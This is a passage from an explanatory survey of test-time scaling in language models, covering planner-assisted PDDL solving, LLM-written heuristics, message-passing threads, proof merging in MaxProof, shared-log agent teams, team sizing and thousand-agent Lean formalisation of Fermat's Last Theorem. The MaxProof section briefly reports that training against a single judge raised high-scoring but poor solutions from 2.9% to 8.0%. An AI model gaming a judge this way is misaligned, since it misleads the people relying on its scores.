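A language model can instead describe the problem and leave the search to a planner. In La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a model turns an ordinary description into PDDL files, a validation program reports errors, and further model calls repair them. A conventional planner then finds the plan, and the model translates it back into ordinary language. On four PlanBench tasks, the success rates were:

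| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The 100% scores are therefore results for GPT-5.4 combined with the planner. Without the planner, GPT-5.4 averaged 28% on the four tasks, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. GPT-5.4's scores alone therefore seem to understate its ability, perhaps because it ran with little or no reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing from the planner because it had almost no room to improve.

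The planner guarantees only that its plan solves the problem in the PDDL files. If the model has misread the description, the plan may solve the wrong problem. The planner also didn't help GPT-5.4 with trip planning, where the model scored 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% either way. La Malfa and colleagues used another language model to compare the final plans with reference answers, and they warn that such judges are unreliable.

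The model can also write the heuristic. In their earlier study, Corrêa and colleagues had models write 25 candidate heuristics in Python for each domain, tested them on training tasks and kept the best. On 720 new tasks, a simple Python planner solved 120 with blind search, 243 with the FF heuristic and 373 with DeepSeek-R1's heuristics. Fast Downward, a much faster planner, solved 324 with its best standard heuristic. Writing all 200 of R1's candidates cost about $6, and the planner needed no further model calls.

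R1's heuristic for Spanner assigns a separate spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough, a shortage that FF fails to detect. It solved 70 of the 90 tasks, compared with 30 for FF. R1's heuristics also solved far more tasks than FF in Blocksworld (66 against 24), but about the same number in Sokoban (30 against 31) and only slightly more in Rovers (32 against 28). The direct test of Gemini showed a similar pattern, which makes it more likely that the models' advantage comes from spotting domain-specific rules.

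This arrangement also works without PDDL. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), the task and the heuristic are both Rust programs, so the planner can handle problems that are awkward to write in PDDL. Its results often matched those of the best planners for tasks with numerical quantities.

Gestrin and Seipp used models to develop heuristics that work in any domain. Three models repeatedly rewrote existing heuristics in C++, and a program tested each new version and kept the best at different trade-offs between speed and accuracy. Each run made 320 attempts and cost between about $16 and $33. The best new heuristic solved 368 of the 720 tasks, compared with 352 for the best hand-made one. The researchers chose it from 18 main runs based on its results on the test tasks, so selection may account for some of the lead.

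That run had started from the blind heuristic, and the models produced a variant of FF, probably because they had memorized it during training. Their main addition was a penalty when several actions in the easier plan change the same thing, which suggests that those actions may interfere with each other. The new heuristics can overestimate the distance to the goal, so they can't guarantee the shortest plans. But a mistake in a heuristic can't produce an invalid plan, because the search program still applies every action according to the rules.

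## Parallel chains that share their findings

A classical planner keeps every state it has found on one list, so it can return to any of them when a path fails. Independently sampled chains share nothing, so if one of a hundred proves a useful lemma, the other ninety-nine continue without it, and drawing more samples eventually stops helping. Several designs let chains run in parallel while exchanging what they find. They differ mainly in which chains receive a result and when.

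### Fork and join

In the simplest design, fork and join, a parent chain splits a problem into parts, starts a separate thread on each part and waits. Suppose a proof has three cases. The parent writes 1,000 tokens to describe the cases, and the threads need 2,000, 3,000 and 9,000 tokens. When the last thread finishes, a program copies the three results into the parent's text, and the parent writes another 1,000 tokens to complete the proof.

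A single chain would have written all 16,000 tokens in order. With fork and join the user waits for only 11,000, because the threads run side by side. But the parent has to wait for the slowest thread, and a lemma found in the first case can't help with the third until the parent starts another round.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 to work roughly this way, according to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*. The model has one tool that creates a sub-agent with its own instructions and another that assigns it a task.

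### The limit on speed

Let s be the share of the work that has to happen in order. If k threads divide the rest evenly, the job takes s + (1 − s)/k of its original time, so the speed-up is at most

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}.$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With s = 0.2, it gives:

| Threads | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 |

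Adding threads can't make the work more than five times faster, because the part that must run in order still takes a fifth of the original time. Real systems gain less because the parts are uneven and exchanging results takes time.

The law is about how long a fixed amount of work takes. It doesn't limit the chance of finding a new idea, because threads searching for one make different attempts instead of dividing one job. If an hour-long attempt has a 2% chance of finding the idea, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance within the same hour. The true figure would be lower, since copies of a model tend to fail on the same problems.

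### Threads that send each other messages

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, let threads communicate directly instead of through a parent. In their Message Passing Language Models, the model can write four commands: start a thread, send a message, wait for a message, and stop. A program outside the model carries them out. On a Sudoku, one round works as follows:

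1. The parent starts one thread for each cell and sends it the grid.
2. Each thread lists the values its cell can still take.
3. A thread with only one possible value sends that value to the parent and to the threads for the same row, column and box, then stops.
4. A thread with several possible values waits for messages like these, crosses out the values they contain and checks its list again.

This keeps each thread's text short. Suppose a task takes T rounds with N threads, and each thread needs messages of M tokens from k others. Leaving out constant factors, and assuming that a thread's own reasoning grows in proportion to the messages it receives, the longest text that any one thread must hold is:

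| Design | Longest text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | TNkM | It contains the work of every thread |
| Fork and join | TNM | The parent collects a message from every thread in each round |
| Message passing | TkM | A thread receives messages only from its neighbours |

A 25×25 Sudoku has 625 cells, each with 64 neighbours, so message passing should make the longest text about a tenth as long as it is with fork and join.

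Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on worked solutions in each of the three formats, and also tested two large reasoning models without tools:

| Puzzles solved | 4×4 | 9×9 | 16×16 | 25×25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 100% | 100% | 92% | 72% |
| Fork and join | 100% | 93% | – | – |
| One chain | 99% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 45% | 20% |

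A dash means that training on grids of that size required too much context or computation. The large models are a poor comparison, as the researchers acknowledge. The small model had learned this exact procedure, while the large models had only general training and attempted 20 puzzles of each size. The puzzles also needed no search, because at every point some cell had only one possible value. The comparison with fork and join is fairer, since both methods used the same small model. On 9×9 grids, message passing took 15 seconds per puzzle, while fork and join took 60.

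The 3-SAT problems did need search. Each thread simplifies the formula, picks a variable and starts two more threads, one for each value of the variable. When one of them reports a solution, the parent thread immediately stops the other, whereas a fork-and-join parent waits for both. Suppose the wrong branch takes 1,000 steps to fail and the right one succeeds in 10. Fork and join takes 1,000 steps, and a single chain that tries the wrong branch first takes 1,010. Two threads with early stopping take 10, which is about a hundred times faster. Amdahl's law allows far less than that for two threads, but it assumes the work is divided, and stopping early avoids most of the work.

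The experiments used problems with 8 to 20 variables, and message passing was faster than the other designs at every size. Its advantage was largest when one branch was much longer than the other, as in the example. Single chains ran out of context on problems with more than 12 variables.

The rules of Sudoku determine which threads need each other's results. In most problems the model would have to work this out, which Liu and colleagues call a key limitation. They ran a first test on questions about long documents, using prompts and no extra training. Each thread read one part of the text, and the parent could send it follow-up questions. They compared this with a fork-and-join system, whose threads end after answering once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, message passing raised accuracy from 29.7% to 37.8% and cut waiting time from 106 seconds to 61. With the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it halved waiting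 time but left average accuracy unchanged, and accuracy on questions about code fell from 52% to 28%.

### Merging and repairing whole attempts

Chains can also share results after each has attempted the whole problem. In repeated merging, the model might write sixteen solutions, then read them in groups of four and write a new solution from each group. The new solutions go into the next round. Suppose one solution in a group has the right equations but an arithmetic slip, while the other three have correct arithmetic but a wrong equation. All four answers are wrong, so a vote will fail, but the model can still reach the correct answer when merging by taking the right equations and solving them carefully. Merging can also fail if the model discards a correct solution that disagrees with the other three.

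MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, keeps a pool of proofs that its M3 model criticises and repairs. With this system, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 36 out of 42 on those of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *MaxProof*. A company post, MiniMax's *MaxProof*, describes a typical run:

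1. The model writes 32 proofs independently.
2. It checks each proof four times, which gives a score between 0 and 1, and sums up the proof's idea and main flaw in one sentence.
3. A program picks four high-scoring proofs that differ from one another. For each, the model writes two new proofs: one repairs the errors, and the other takes a new direction. The prompt includes the one-sentence summaries of other candidates, so the model can learn from their mistakes.
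4. The model checks the eight new proofs, and the program adds them to the pool.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to ten times, but stop early once two proofs have passed all four checks.
6. The proofs that passed, or the best four if the search didn't stop early, enter a knockout tournament with three votes per comparison.

At these settings, a problem takes at most 112 proofs and 448 checks. The search uses both repairs and fresh starts because repair alone can keep polishing a proof whose approach is wrong, while a fresh start can ruin one that was nearly right. It waits for two passing proofs because the verifier may pass a single proof by mistake. MiniMax got some of its largest gains by making the verifier separate what a proof states from what the verifier filled in.

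When the company trained an earlier model against a single judge, the share of solutions that the judge scored highly but an independent scorer rated poorly rose from 2.9% to 8.0%, and the solutions became longer and more formulaic. A search at test time can have a milder form of this problem, because it also keeps solutions that score well.

For some problems, the first 32 proofs already included one with full marks, so part of M3's score came from plain sampling. The gain from the extra work is easier to see in another system. The model in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) scored 21 points on IMO 2025 and 15 on USAMO 2026 when it wrote its proofs directly. With test-time scaling, it scored 35 on both, and the gold-medal cutoffs were 35 for the IMO and 25 for the USAMO.

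More checking doesn't help when all the checkers make the same mistake. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, that officially took part in the 2026 Olympiad. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal line. Four of its proofs received full marks. The official graders gave the other two one point each, although the search's verifier and a separate jury of models had both given them credit.

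### Agents with a shared log

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange results while they work. Several copies of the same model share a workspace without a manager or fixed roles. Each agent first claims a numbered slot and declares an approach that no other agent has taken. It then posts its measurements and failures to a common log. An agent should adopt another's approach only after that approach has produced a clearly better result, and should keep some variation of its own.

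The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games that come without instructions. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and counted a game as solved if an agent cleared every level:

| Agents | Solved by a team | Solved by the same number of independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

A team of k agents therefore matched at least 4k independent ones. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but independent agents would have needed about four to five times the teams' tokens to match their results.

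Teams of five produced complete solutions in only four of the 25 games. On one of them, none of 64 single agents succeeded, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Even with five times the usual number of moves, a single agent never got above 10% on that game.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. A task has m stages, and agent i needs time $X_{ij}$ for stage j. The best of k independent agents finishes after

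$$T_{\text{best}} = \min_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij},$$

while a team that shares each breakthrough finishes after

$$T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i X_{ij}.$$

One agent may need one hour for the first stage and nine for the second, while another needs nine and then one. Each takes ten hours alone, but together they take two if they share their findings.

The difference grows with the number of stages. Suppose there are ten stages, each takes an agent one hour on average, and a discovery is equally likely at any moment. A team of five that shares its discoveries has a 99.5% chance of finishing within four hours, while the chance that at least one of five independent agents finishes is 4%. The team still has to complete the stages in order, but its agents can search for each discovery in parallel. This ideal case assumes that sharing takes no time and that the agents keep trying different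 things after they share.

One team run shows such a relay. The task was to write a program that packs irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed putting each tile where it touches the most filled cells, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message in the log and made it fast enough for a thorough search. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents and a previous record of 0.894.

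Independent agents did better than agents that shared their findings when computation was scarce. On ARC-AGI-3, they stayed ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. When five agents had to split one agent's usual number of moves, they did worse than a single agent on both games tested.

Teams also did no better than independent attempts when progress was hard to measure. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its official check only at the end, and the feedback available earlier is often incomplete. Two independent attempts solved 62.4% of the tasks, and a team of two solved 60.7%. The gap is too small to show that communication did harm, especially with only two team runs. But the result fits the model, which predicts no advantage when only one stage can be verified.

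A team may have little room to improve on a stronger model. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize.

### How large a team should be

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that 100 agents did better when split into small, separate teams than when working as one. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on tasks such as speeding up GPU code and formalising mathematics, with 12 hours per agent and an automatic score for every submission. Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 independent agents on all but two of the 12 tasks. The researchers tried a single team of 100 on only four tasks, and the ten small teams scored higher each time. On those four tasks, a single team's score fell when it grew from 64 agents to 100.

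Their explanation treats each team as one draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is then on average

$$\mu + \sigma a_N,$$

where $a_N$ is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task about classifying the points of a graph, the numbers were:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 81.7 |
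| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 92.1 |

Working together raises the mean, and running ten teams still leaves several results to choose from. A team of 100 produces only one result, so it would need a much higher mean to do as well. The bell curve is a rough fit, but it predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks.

Doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its mean score on the graph task only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours, the same total agent time, raised it by 5.4 points. These were working sessions rather than single chains of thought, but the small gain from doubling the time resembles the plateau in the experiments that forced chains to continue.

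Wang and colleagues also found that teams did worse with a manager that assigned the work. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) used a lead agent with up to sixteen workers and found gains over solo agents, but at substantially higher cost. Whether a manager helps may depend on how well the task divides into separate jobs.

### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

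Formalising a known proof is easy to divide into parts, because Lean can check each lemma separately. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the project had already proved. The work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on.

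*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the result without that platform and with no researcher directing them. The agents received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. A lead agent assigned work to the other 999. All of them used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. A grader checked each proof they submitted to the common code.

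| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The second run was about nine times as fast, but the number of agents accounts for only part of this. The agents ran a newer model, started with lemmas from the first proof and needed a third as many tokens. The team wrote about three times as many tokens per hour as the September team, although it had at least ten times as many agents. Many agents may therefore have spent much of their time waiting for Lean, for other agents' results or for something to do. The run is good evidence that a very large team can coordinate on a task with a known route, but it didn't test whether such a team can find a new route.

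OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, did produce new mathematics. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof, also formalised in Lean, that smooth solutions can break down in finite time. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, according to a passage quoted in Willison's (2026) post of the same name, and formalising it took another 17 hours.

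*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, describes how OpenAI divided the computation. Agents could send messages within their group, and the group that found the proof ran around 10,000 agents at once. Researchers chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. Nobody tried a single agent, so it is unknown how much the group's size contributed.

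### Naam's case against swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that more agents solve many problems faster but help much less with solving harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He therefore doesn't expect today's models to keep making major discoveries, even with billions of copies running at once, unless agents become much better at dividing the work. He adds that the data are limited and that his view could change.

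Much of the later evidence supports Naam on diminishing returns. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the first 50 independent agents achieved at least 81% of the gain from 100, and single teams got worse beyond 64 agents. *Avalon-M1* reports that when Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred agents with Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, larger teams scored higher, but with diminishing returns. The Fermat run also fits Naam's view, since its main achievement was speed.

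Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence is harder to defend. In the ten-stage example, sharing makes a team faster, and under a four-hour deadline the added speed alone raises its chance of success from 4% to 99.5%. Park and colleagues observed something similar in practice, on the game that no single agent solved. A single agent with five times the moves did not come close to solving it, which counts against a reply Naam could make, that a single agent might have solved it eventually.

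The results also depend on how the agents work together, so it is risky to extend a curve from a hundred agents to a billion. On the tasks where a single team of 100 did worse than one of 64, ten teams of ten scored higher than either the team of 100 or 100 separate agents. Epoch AI similarly argues that forecasts of technological progress need to estimate how quickly the ability to use many researchers at once will improve, as well as how many researchers there will be. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed with dozens of agents, but within months a team of 1,000 could coordinate through an ordinary database.
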